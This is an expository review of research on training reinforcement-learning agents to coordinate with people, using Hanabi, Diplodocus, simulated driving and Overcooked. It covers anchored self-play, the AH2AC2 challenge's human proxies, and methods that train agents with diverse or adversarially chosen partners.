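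Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 50 games each, with one agent and six people per game and 62 people in total. A player's score is a share of the game, so seven equal players would average 14.3%. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, a best response to the clone averaged 23%, and a self-play agent trained without human data averaged 13%, all with standard errors of about 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not clearly separate Diplodocus from the best response. The difference was much clearer in games among agents alone, where the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% to 29% and the best response averaged 18%.

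The experiment also showed that an agent can start from human play and still drift away from it if later training gives it no reason to stay close. An agent that began as a clone and continued with ordinary self-play became steadily worse at predicting human moves, whereas Diplodocus improved its score and kept its accuracy high. Dizdarević and colleagues saw a similar drift in Hanabi, where human proxies trained with a penalty weight of 0 or 0.01 moved much further from the clone than proxies trained with larger weights.

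### Anchored self-play in driving

Researchers have also applied anchors to simulated driving, where an agent that trains only with copies of itself may reach its destination safely but in ways that other drivers would not expect. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchored self-play to a large pretrained model of human driving. The resulting policies were about 50 times smaller and 10 times faster than leading imitation models, and they behaved more realistically than earlier self-play agents.

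*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler anchor, a behavioural clone of 30 minutes of driving. The agents earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. This reward contained nothing about human driving style, so any difference in style came from the anchor.

Their training objective uses the divergence in the opposite direction from piKL, as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{anc}},\pi)$. This penalises the agent heavily for almost never doing something that human drivers do, and less for occasionally doing something they don't. Jacob and colleagues had found that the exact form of the penalty was not critical in their games.

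The researchers tested the agents in traffic where all other road users replayed recorded human trajectories. The anchor reduced the share of scenarios in which the agent caused a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%, but the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Anchored agents also took longer to finish their journeys, about 64 time steps instead of 38. They kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions, whereas agents without an anchor rushed to collect their reward.

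These recorded drivers cannot react. If the agent hesitates, a real driver might wait, wave or swerve, but the recorded car keeps going, sometimes into the back of the agent's car. The test measures whether the agent fits in with what people did on one occasion. It doesn't show whether people could predict the agent, or how the agent would cope with someone who responded inconsistently. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the agent caused collisions at a rate of between 2.1% and 2.8%.

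Agents trained directly against the recordings caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenarios when tested against them, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of the agent controlled all the cars. As with the Hanabi clone, training with the test partner inflates the score. Cornelisse and colleagues think self-play helps because the partners react, and because they improve from near-random beginners to competent drivers during training.

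### When the anchor is wrong about people

An anchor keeps the agent close to a model of people, but the agent can still behave in ways that people would not. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this problem for an anchor that uses Bayesian reasoning to predict a trusted person's behaviour. The predictor must assign some probability to actions that the person would never take, because its data cannot rule them out. An agent can therefore take one of these actions with only a small divergence from the predictor, and so a modest penalty, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

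In the paper's formal setting, more data helps only a little. A designer who wants to stop the agent from reaching near-maximal reward needs a fairly tight limit on the divergence, and can relax it only extremely slowly as the data grows. The paper is concerned with safety in settings where maximizing the reward would be harmful. A Hanabi team wants the maximum reward, so it faces the milder danger that the agent may make moves no person can interpret.

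The size of the penalty in piKL3 shows how this could happen. Suppose no person would give a certain hint, but the clone assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. At $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty is about 0.7 points compared with a move the clone is almost certain to make. If the hint earns an extra point by exploiting a quirk of the training partner, the agent will give it. A larger $\lambda$ would prevent this but also hold the agent closer to the mistakes the clone learned from people.

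## What can be done with only a little human data?

The human model behind piKL3 was trained on about 240,000 games, and few tasks have that much human data. Dizdarević and colleagues set up the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge to test how well agents can do with much less. They collected 147,621 two- and three-player Hanabi games from the website hanab.live, released 3,079 of them and kept the rest private. Entrants may train their agents on the released games, and the agents then play with human proxies built from the full collection. The researchers' own best two-player entry used no human data.

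### The released games and the hidden partners

The release contains 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. For their own entries, the researchers trained on 1,000 games of each kind and used the rest to check progress. A thousand two-player games contain about 65,000 moves, compared with more than 6 million in the full two-player collection. The players follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of techniques that people learn and combine in different ways. They are also good at the game, averaging 23.37 points in the released two-player games, with no score below 13.

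There are two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games. Each began as a behavioural clone with a memory of the game so far. The researchers then trained it further in self-play with independent proximal policy optimisation, using the clone as an anchor. The network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{IPPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BC}},\pi_\theta),$$

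where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{IPPO}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the clone and $\pi_\theta$ is the proxy. The divergence runs in the same direction as in Cornelisse and colleagues' driving study. The final proxies used a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3.

This second stage mostly prevented games in which the team lost all its lives and so scored zero. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of their games, and the proxies in 0.1% or less. The three-player clones scored zero in 66% and 76% of their games, and the proxies in under 0.4%.

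In a separate experiment with a two-player clone, the choice of $\lambda$ involved a tradeoff between human-like play and reliability. The table shows how often each agent's most probable action matched the human move in unseen games, along with the results of 5,000 self-play games.

| $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Zero-score games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
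| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone itself predicted 67.4% of the moves, so a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, and it eliminated the zero scores. With no penalty, however, the agent lost most of what it had learned from people.

Dizdarević and colleagues tested whether the finished proxies still played like people. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of human moves in unseen games, and the human move was among their four most probable actions 95% of the time. The three-player proxies predicted about 44%, compared with 51% for the clones. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information on the cards they played. They usually scored well when paired with the original clones, although some of those games failed completely.

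The researchers also reviewed one proxy game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the H-Group conventions. In one lapse, a player should have played its blue 3 but failed to do so for three turns in a row. The researchers describe most of the mistakes as human-like, but did not review any human games in the same way for comparison. None of these checks involved a live human partner, which they acknowledge would be the ultimate test.

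To enter the challenge, a team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games in each setting. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, which sends the agent only what a player in its seat could see. This prevents entrants from training with the test partners, a practice that inflated the scores of several agents in earlier studies. In an optional second part, agents predict the moves in unseen human games.

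### Scores with the proxies

The researchers entered several agents. They trained the regularised agent the same way as the proxies, but its clone learned from only 1,000 games. Fictitious co-play, a method from Strouse and colleagues, trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. The last row shows the scores a best response can reach when its clone learns from the full collection, which entrants cannot use. Each cell gives the mean score, with the median in brackets.

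| Agent | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 (22) | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 games | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Regularised self-play | 1,000 games | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
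| Clone alone | 1,000 games | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |

Off-belief learning has no three-player score because the researchers used an existing trained agent and had only its two-player version. Regularised self-play scored highest among the agents trained for three-player Hanabi, but a general-purpose language model did slightly better.

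Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot make effective use of small human datasets. This is true in that no method with 1,000 games beat off-belief learning in the two-player game, but the data clearly helped some agents. The best response to the small clone, for example, scored 9 points more than ordinary self-play. Human data might also improve off-belief learning, but none of the entries combined the two.

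The off-belief agent's score also depends heavily on which proxy it plays with. In the original study, level 4 averaged 16.76 points with the Board Game Arena clone, compared with 21.04 here. The challenge's proxies are stronger players and come from a different community, and either difference could explain the gap. The score of 21.04 is therefore not a general estimate of how well the agent would play with people.

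### Why a clone of 1,000 games collapses

Players who average 23 points rarely waste all their hints or lose two lives early, so a small sample of their games gives a clone few examples of how to recover from these mistakes. Once the clone makes an odd move, it may face a position unlike any in its data and have to guess. A bad guess leads to an even less familiar position, where the next guess is likely to be worse.

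These errors do great damage in Hanabi because the third misplayed card reduces the score to zero. If a team has a 1% chance of misplaying a card on each of its 65 turns, independent of earlier turns, it will lose all three lives in about 3% of games. With a 5% chance, it will lose them in about 64%. Real errors tend to follow one another, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a clone can choose reasonable moves most of the time and still have a median score of zero. The small two-player clone predicted 46% of human moves in unseen games and averaged 2.12 points with the proxies.

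A weak clone does less damage as a training partner than as a player. An agent trained as a best response to the clone learns its own moves from reward and needs the clone mainly to learn how people give and read hints. It can also learn to keep the game in positions the clone handles well. This may be why the agent scored 17 points more than the clone, although its own most probable move matched the human move only 25% of the time.

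The regularised agent matched 40% of human moves but scored almost 7 points less than the best response. One likely reason is that its penalty applies in every position, including those where the clone's predictions are unreliable. The agent must then keep some probability on the moves the clone favours, even if they are blunders. When the anchor came from the full collection, the same method produced proxies that average 22.76 points with each other. The study did not test this explanation directly, and some of the gap between the regularised agent and the best response may arise because only the regularised agent had a memory.

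In three-player games the order reversed. The best response dropped to 11.89 points, and its top choice matched the human move only 7% of the time. Some of its training games included two clones, and even clones trained on the full three-player collection lost most of their games with each other. The agent probably learns little about cooperation from games that end early with two failing partners.

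These results also cast doubt on prediction accuracy as a way to choose an agent. Of the three agents trained on 1,000 games, the two-player best response cooperated far better than the other two, even though it predicted people much worse. The researchers had used prediction accuracy to choose among versions of the same agent. They trained three versions of each agent that used human data and kept the one that best predicted moves in the validation games. The versions hardly differed, so the choice probably mattered little here.

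### Using a few observations to choose a convention

A small dataset is more useful if the agent needs it only to learn which convention people use and can learn everything else in simulation. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) gives the example of self-driving cars that learn in a simulator to avoid each other but settle on the wrong side of the road. A few observations of real traffic, though too few to learn driving from, would show the cars which side to use.

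Their method, observationally augmented self-play, trains all the players together and adds a reward for agreeing with the recorded actions. Player $i$ maximises

$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i}\ln\pi_i(a\mid s),$$

where $J_i$ is the player's expected reward, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, and $\mathcal{D}_i$ is a small set of situations paired with the actions that someone in that role took. Regularised self-play in the Hanabi challenge also combines reward with imitation, but it consults a clone in every position. Here the imitation term covers only situations that someone actually recorded. In all other positions the agent learns from reward, so it has no reason to copy a clone's guesses.

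Lerer and Peysakhovich explain why a few observations can be enough by analysing a simpler process, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to each other. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which this process reaches it. Changing the players' initial policies to match the observed actions never shrinks the observed convention's basin, and enlarges it for at least one possible observation.

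The proof assumes that the process always converges, and that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response does too. Traffic roughly fits this description, since each extra driver on the left gives the others more reason to keep left.

The theorem uses the data only to set the starting point, because enforcing the observations throughout training could create new conventions that nobody follows. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. They can settle on all A or all B. If one player must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, an arrangement that would not otherwise be stable. The practical method instead adds the data during training, and gradually reducing $\lambda$ may avoid this problem. A constant $\lambda$ worked well enough in the reported experiments.

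They tested the method in three small simulations:

- **Traffic.** Ten drivers crossed a grid to reach their goals and lost points for collisions. Separate training runs settled on either the left or the right side of the road. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough to guide a new agent to the correct side, but far too few to clone a competent driver.
- **Language.** A speaker told a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols. This allows 6,840 different codes. A clone could learn the speaker's role, which only matches landmarks to symbols, but failed as a listener, which also has to move to the right place. Augmented self-play learned both with a relatively small number of observations.
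- **Hunting.** Two players could collect plants worth 1 point, or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Ordinary self-play never learned to hunt the stag, because hunting pays nothing until the partner hunts too. With a moderate number of observations of a hunting pair, the new agent often learned to join in.

In the hunting game, the agent used the data to learn a better convention than self-play could find even with a familiar partner. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) suggests also starting self-play from a model trained on the recorded data, and argues that this can only improve the chance of learning the right convention. However, the Hanabi agent with $\lambda=0$ drifted, which suggests that a human-like start is not enough on its own.

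All the partners in these experiments were programs that followed one stable convention. The method needs this because it treats the observations as samples from a single equilibrium. If half the recorded drivers keep left and half keep right, the data don't show which convention to follow. The method also rewards the agent for copying a distracted driver's mistake, and with only two observations per driver, one mistake could matter. Hanabi would be a much harder test because H-Group players mix techniques within a single game. The challenge's published baselines do not include the method.

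### Starting a human model from competent play

Augmented self-play uses human data to steer the agent, while *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) uses it to build a better model of the human partner. A clone, which is a neural network trained to imitate people, normally starts with random weights and acts almost at random, so it uses much of its data to learn the basics of the task. Yang and colleagues instead start the clone from the weights of an agent that has already learned to play well through self-play. The clone then only has to learn from the human data how people differ from good players. This approach assumes that people are closer to optimal than to random, which is weaker than assuming that they play well.

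The researchers tested the idea in a version of Overcooked with about $10^{13}$ possible kitchens, so that the models had to work in kitchens they had never seen. A simulated person, with settings partly fitted to real human data, played one game in each of 40 kitchens. Twenty of those games served as training data. The researchers then tested the models in five new kitchens of varying difficulty.

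The ordinary clone earned nothing in any of the five. It began some of the steps but always got stuck before delivering a soup. The clone that started from self-play could complete the task and scored much closer to the simulated person. Retraining only the network's last layer worked slightly better still, which suggests that good players and the simulated person can share most of their internal description of the kitchen.

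Prediction scores did not reveal this difference. Both kinds of clone had almost the same cross-entropy on the unseen games because the ordinary clone gave too much probability to waiting, which the simulated person did on about 55% of steps. Laidlaw and Dragan's control model had benefited from the "stay" action in the same way.

Yang and colleagues then trained a best response to each model and paired it with the simulated person. The best responses to the improved clones scored highest in almost every kitchen, sometimes by only a small margin. They tended to stay out of the person's way, while self-play agents often forced the person to change course. The best response to the ordinary clone did worse than self-play, so a human model that has learned too little can be a worse training partner than an agent that plays nothing like a person.

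Self-play did well here partly because the simulated partner's main weakness was slowness. Yang and colleagues report that the partner's strategy otherwise differed little from a self-play agent's, which favours a method that begins with self-play. The starting model would be harder to correct for someone who had a different plan or changed plans between games. The study tested one simulated partner, whose errors the researchers had designed or fitted in advance, and did not include real people.

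### Adding human data to a convention-free agent

In Hanabi, an agent trained by ordinary self-play would be a poor starting point for a human model, because it would first have to unlearn its private conventions. An agent trained with off-belief learning has few arbitrary conventions to unlearn, so 1,000 games might be enough to teach it some of the H-Group conventions. Researchers could fine-tune it directly on those games, or use it in place of the self-play agent when they build a clone.

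As of October 2026, there appears to be no published method that fits a convention-free policy to a small human dataset in this way. There also appear to be no published challenge results beyond the original baselines. The organisers' project site, AH2AC2, reports those same baselines. Fukushima and Puphal used the released games as a second, independently collected dataset when measuring human conventions.

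Such a method has limited room to improve the score in the two-player challenge, where off-belief learning is only 1.55 points behind the best response trained with the full collection. The three-player game is a better test because the best agent trained on 1,000 games is almost 5 points behind the corresponding best response.

Suitable three-player starting policies now exist. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained a new three-player off-belief agent that scored 24.47 in cross-play, up from 23.02 for the original. They also found a much simpler way to avoid arbitrary conventions. Standard reinforcement learning often includes a small bonus for randomness, and they increased its weight from 0.01 to 0.05. The trained agent always takes its most probable action, so it does not play randomly. In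 three-player Hanabi, the larger bonus raised the cross-play score from 3.57 to 24.28, while self-play fell only from 24.76 to 24.48.

Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus always leads to the same policy, which treats interchangeable options, such as colours, alike. That policy isn't always good. In a version of the cat-or-dog game, Alice can give up 8 points to show Bob the pet and expect 10 when he guesses correctly, for a total of 2. With a large bonus, Bob guesses too randomly during training for Alice to benefit from showing him the pet, so she learns to end the game for 1 point instead. Forkel and colleagues tested their Hanabi agents only with other trained agents, so it is unknown how well the agents would play with the challenge's human proxies, or how much 1,000 human games would improve them.

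## Does training with imperfect partners make an agent robust?

Researchers can train an agent with many flawed partners instead of restricting what the agent may do. A habit that suits only one partner then earns little reward. The methods differ mostly in where the flaws come from, which may be incomplete training, random actions, unusual goals or a model that generates new partners. Researchers have tested all six methods described here with people, always in Overcooked.

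### Half-trained partners

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced, has two stages. The researchers first trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed. They saved each agent at three points: before any training, when it earned half its final reward, and at the end. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to maximise its average score with them,

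$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}J(\pi,\pi_k),$$

where $N$ is the number of saved partners and $\pi_k$ is the policy of partner $k$. The different seeds supply different conventions, and the unfinished agents supply different levels of skill. The partners have to stay frozen, because otherwise they would learn to accommodate the new agent and it would have less need to accommodate them.

The unfinished partners mattered a great deal. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per 540-step game for agents trained with the full pool, with finished partners only, and with finished partners whose neural networks varied in design.

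| Test partner | Full pool | Finished partners only | Finished partners, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human clone | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The last row favors the full pool because that pool already contained other untrained agents. The human clone is a fairer test, and with that partner the full pool more than doubled the score. Part of that gain may come simply from having more partners, since removing the unfinished versions leaves a third as many.

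In the trial with 114 people, each person played 20 one-minute games. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 for each comparison), including the version that trained only with finished partners. The fictitious co-play agent also used the two pots almost equally, as people did. The other agents strongly preferred one pot, like the self-play agents that waited at the top pot in Carroll and colleagues' study.

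As a control, the trial trained a population of 32 agents with one another, where the earlier study had used only three. With people, this population delivered about as many soups as the best response to a human clone. That weakens the case that a human-like partner is essential, but the clone was poor. Strouse and colleagues had only five human games per kitchen, and they split those between the training clone and the test proxy.

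A half-trained network is also an odd stand-in for a human beginner. The network starts out choosing its actions almost arbitrarily, whereas a person who has never played Overcooked already knows that soup needs ingredients and that someone has to serve it.

### Random actions

Training a whole population is slow. Yan, Guo and colleagues, in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, proposed a cheaper method called E3T, which needs only one partner. The partner is a copy of the learning agent that sometimes acts at random:

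$$\pi_p=\varepsilon\,\pi_r+(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_e,$$

where $\pi_e$ is the agent's current policy, $\pi_r$ picks every action with equal probability, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of random choices. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 in four of the five kitchens. Overcooked has six actions, so a random choice sometimes matches the intended one, and the partner departs from its plan on about 42% of steps.

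The agent has a second network that predicts the partner's next action from its last five moves. Each part helped on average when the researchers tested it separately with other trained agents.

E3T took 1.9 hours to train on one kitchen, compared with 7.6 for fictitious co-play and 17.9 for maximum entropy population-based training (MEP). MEP builds a pool of self-play agents and gives them extra reward for choosing different actions in the same situation. When paired with human proxies, E3T averaged 114.1 points, MEP 89.7 and fictitious co-play 71.7.

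Yan and colleagues prove a limit on what this training costs when the partner makes no mistakes. If $\alpha$ is the largest reward available in one step, the best response to the noisy partner scores at most

$$\frac{4\alpha\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

less with the original policy than that policy scores with itself. This guarantee is too loose to be useful in practice. The most that any team could earn is $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound rules nothing out unless $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)/4$. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, that means a random action on fewer than one step in 400.

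The right amount of noise depends on the kitchen. In Coordination Ring, scores rose and then fell as $\varepsilon$ increased, with the best results at 0.3 for trained partners and 0.5 for the human proxy. In Forced Coordination, where the agent depends most on its partner, the researchers removed the noise by setting $\varepsilon$ to 0. Neither cook can serve a soup alone there, so a very erratic partner leaves the agent with little reward to learn from.

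In the human trial, 20 people played 600 rounds with E3T and MEP, and E3T averaged more points. E3T also scores higher than fictitious co-play and self-play in the paper's chart, but the human scores for those two methods came from earlier studies with other participants, so only the comparison with MEP is controlled.

The random actions are independent of one another, so like Boltzmann noise they cannot represent a mistake that a person keeps repeating.

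### Partners with other goals

In fictitious co-play, even the weakest partner was being trained to maximise the game's score, but a person may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where a soup needs either three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are farther away, so every self-play agent in the fictitious co-play pool learned to cook only onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the final agent added onions to it, and the mixed soup matched no order.

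Their solution, hidden-utility self-play, trains partners on a private reward. The designer lists events that a player might care about, such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup, and the partner's reward is

$$R_w=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k,$$

where $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has just happened and $w_k$ is a randomly chosen weight. A large positive weight on tomatoes produces a partner who keeps fetching them. During this stage, the partner trains with a teammate who pursues the normal score and cannot see the private reward. The researchers then discard partners that behave too much alike, and train the final agent with a pool of 36. Half of those are biased, and the other half are MEP agents that pursue the normal score.

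Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward can account for any human policy, as long as the person is consistent and does not adapt. The result is weak because a reward of zero for everything satisfies it. Someone who gains nothing from any action has no reason to act differently. The proof therefore does not show that a random search over a short list of events will find the habits people have.

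The experiments give better support. The researchers wrote simple scripted partners with strong preferences and kept them out of training. With a partner in Distant Tomato that only put tomatoes in pots, hidden-utility self-play scored 277.9 and the next-best method scored 23.3. The gap was much smaller with partners that also served soups. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, every method scored between 290 and 300 with a partner that alternated between placing onions and delivering.

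Sixty volunteers then played with the agents in five groups, each assigned one kitchen. They first explored freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, placing the hidden-utility agent first by a clear margin. They then tried to score as high as possible. In this stage, the hidden-utility agent did about as well as the others in two of the onion-only kitchens and significantly better in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with several soup orders and three pots, it scored 382.52, compared with 323.52 for the next-best agent, largely because it used the middle pot, which the others neglected.

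In Distant Tomato, the agent correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average, and none of the other agents ever did. This is direct evidence that it could follow a preference it would not have chosen itself. However, with five groups, only about a dozen people played in each kitchen. Someone also has to know the game well enough to list the events that matter.

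### Partners who avoid part of the kitchen

State blocking also changes the partner's reward, but needs no list of events. The method in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* takes a situation $\tilde s$ that arose during training and penalises the partner for coming close to it:

$$\tilde r=r-\frac{\alpha}{\lVert s'-\tilde s\rVert+\delta}.$$

Here $r$ is the normal reward, $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partner has to complete the task by another route, such as going round the kitchen the other way. The agent spends half its training with these partners and half with a copy of itself. The agent always receives the normal reward and does not know which state its partner is avoiding.

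A team cannot avoid some states without ruining the game, such as the one in which a cook picks up a dish. The method estimates how much value the team would lose if each state were off limits, $\Delta V(\tilde s)$, and chooses states with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\Delta V(\tilde s))$. Training starts at $\beta=0$, where every state is equally likely to be chosen, and ends at $\beta=1$, where the states that the team most needs are rarely chosen. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score was 168.0 with this schedule, 119.2 when states were chosen uniformly, and 38.3 without any blocked partners.

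The clearest result comes from a simpler game in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. Agents trained with ordinary self-play scored 990.0 with copies of themselves but 77.4 in cross-play. Fictitious co-play scored 236.3 in cross-play, and state blocking scored 957.2. State blocking probably did better because blocking a goal forces the partner to choose another one.

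Forty people played one-minute games of Overcooked with the agents without knowing which method had produced each one. The state-blocking agent scored highest in all five kitchens and collided with people least often. However, the comparison may favor this agent, because the researchers tuned their own method separately for each environment but ran the older methods from the official implementations. They also added E3T's random actions and partner prediction to their method, so the results can't be attributed to state blocking alone.

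### A model that generates partners

A pool contains a fixed number of partners, and a person may resemble none of them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trained a model that can produce new ones. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two connected networks. The encoder reads a recorded game and summarises the player's style in 16 numbers, written $z$. The decoder takes $z$ and the game so far and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

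$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t\ln p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau),\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the recorded game, $\tau_{<t}$ is the part before step $t$, $q$ is the encoder and $p$ is the decoder. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the summaries close to a standard bell-shaped distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, so that a random draw from that distribution gives a plausible player. The agent then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning with a newly drawn partner in each game. Many of these partners fall between the styles in the data.

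The recorded games can come from simulated agents, people or both. A little human data can also steer a model trained on simulated games. The researchers encode the human games and draw partners from around their average $z$ instead of from the whole range. They also retrain the decoder on the human games. They used 15 human games on Counter Circuit from the original Overcooked dataset and collected 38 shorter ones on Multi-strategy Counter, a new kitchen that offers both onion and tomato soup.

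Eighty people played in these two kitchens. The table compares agents trained directly with each set of partners to agents trained with a generative model of the same set. CoMeDi builds its pool from agents that cooperate badly with one another. For human games, training "directly" means training a best response to a behavioural clone.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, directly | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, directly | Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA |
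|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play pool | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP pool | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP pool steered by human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

The generative model helped in seven of the eight direct comparisons, although the gain for the MEP pool in Counter Circuit was not significant (p = 0.639). The model cannot generate behavior that is missing from its training data. For example, the CoMeDi pool never used tomatoes in Multi-strategy Counter, so the partners that GAMMA generated from it didn't either.

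According to the paper's text, the steered version beat the best baselines by 60% and 43%, but the scores in its table imply about 20% and 9%, and the second difference is not significant (p = 0.426). In Multi-strategy Counter, a simple best response to a clone trained on a few dozen human games therefore did nearly as well as the full method.

That result also conflicts with the earlier trial, in which fictitious co-play beat the best response to a clone. Here the best response to a clone scored about twice as much as fictitious co-play in both kitchens. In each trial, the winning approach had more agents or human data than it had in the other trial, which could explain the reversal. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents for their pool and had five human games per kitchen, while Liang and colleagues trained eight agents and had more human data. Neither trial shows that one source of partners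 is better in general.

### Why a plain adversary learns to sabotage

The agent will soon find most of the generated partners easy, so practising with random ones becomes wasteful. In a competitive game, the usual remedy is an adversary that looks for the agent's weaknesses. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails in a cooperative game. An adversary playing the partner would try to minimise the shared score, and the easiest way to do that is to stop cooperating. In a cooking game, for example, a partner who blocks the only passage brings the score to zero whatever the agent does. The agent then learns nothing about working with people, who may be clumsy but usually want the task to succeed.

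Researchers have tried to prevent this by also requiring the partner to score well with a copy of itself. The partner can get around this requirement by learning a handshake, a set of opening moves that lets it recognize its copy. For example, it might start every game by stepping left twice. If its teammate does the same, the two cook normally. Otherwise, the partner blocks the passage for the rest of the game. Training rewards this behavior because the partner scores well with its copy and terribly with everyone else.

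Chaudhary and colleagues avoid the problem with a method called GOAT. They train a GAMMA model on games between MEP agents and then freeze it, so the adversary can only choose the 16 numbers that select a partner from the model. Because the model learned from players who were trying to cooperate, those partners should not deliberately sabotage the game. Qu and colleagues' penalty served much the same purpose by keeping their adversary close to the expected partner.

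The second change concerns what the adversary looks for. Let $P$ be the selected partner and $C$ the agent in training. The adversary maximises the regret,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(P,C)=J(P,P)-J(P,C),$$

which is the partner's score with its own copy minus its score with the agent. The agent tries to reduce the regret, and since it has no influence on the first term, that amounts to raising the team's score. The following made-up scores show how the two objectives differ.

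| Partner | With its own copy | With the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes onions across the counter | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Fills pots but never serves | 0 | 80 | −80 |

An adversary that minimises the score would pick the cook in the corner, from whom the agent can learn little. One that maximises regret would pick the cook who passes onions, who plays well but in a way the agent can't yet handle. When the researchers tried minimising the score with the same frozen model, the adversary settled mostly on one group of unproductive partners, including one that stood still in a corner. When it maximised regret, it kept moving to new partners, presumably because the agent had learned to play with the old ones.

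In a trial with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% more than GAMMA in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from GAMMA or ordinary MEP, which the researchers attribute to all three being close to the best possible score. They report p-values as small as $10^{-180}$ for Multi-strategy Counter, the harder kitchen. But each person played only six rounds, one with each agent, and a test that treated each round as one observation could hardly produce a p-value that small. The analysis probably counted units smaller than a round, which are not independent, so the direction of the result is more believable than the p-values.

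Selecting partners by regret tends to leave out weak ones. The third cook in the table is a useful teammate for an agent that serves the soup, but two such cooks together would earn nothing, so the adversary isn't rewarded for choosing one. Yu and colleagues' onion-placing script, for example, would never serve a soup when paired with a copy of itself, yet their agent scored 376.8 with it in Asymmetric Advantages. GOAT therefore concentrates on capable partners with unfamiliar habits and gives little practice with people who can do only part of the job.

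### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

All these methods are based on the assumption that an agent becomes rigid because its partners are too similar. It may also become rigid because it always practises in the same kitchen, where it can memorise one efficient route and one division of labour. Cross-environment cooperation, which Jha, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the layout throughout training. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the agent has no memorised route and has to respond to where its partner is and what they are carrying. It should then learn general habits, such as giving way, that are useful with many partners.

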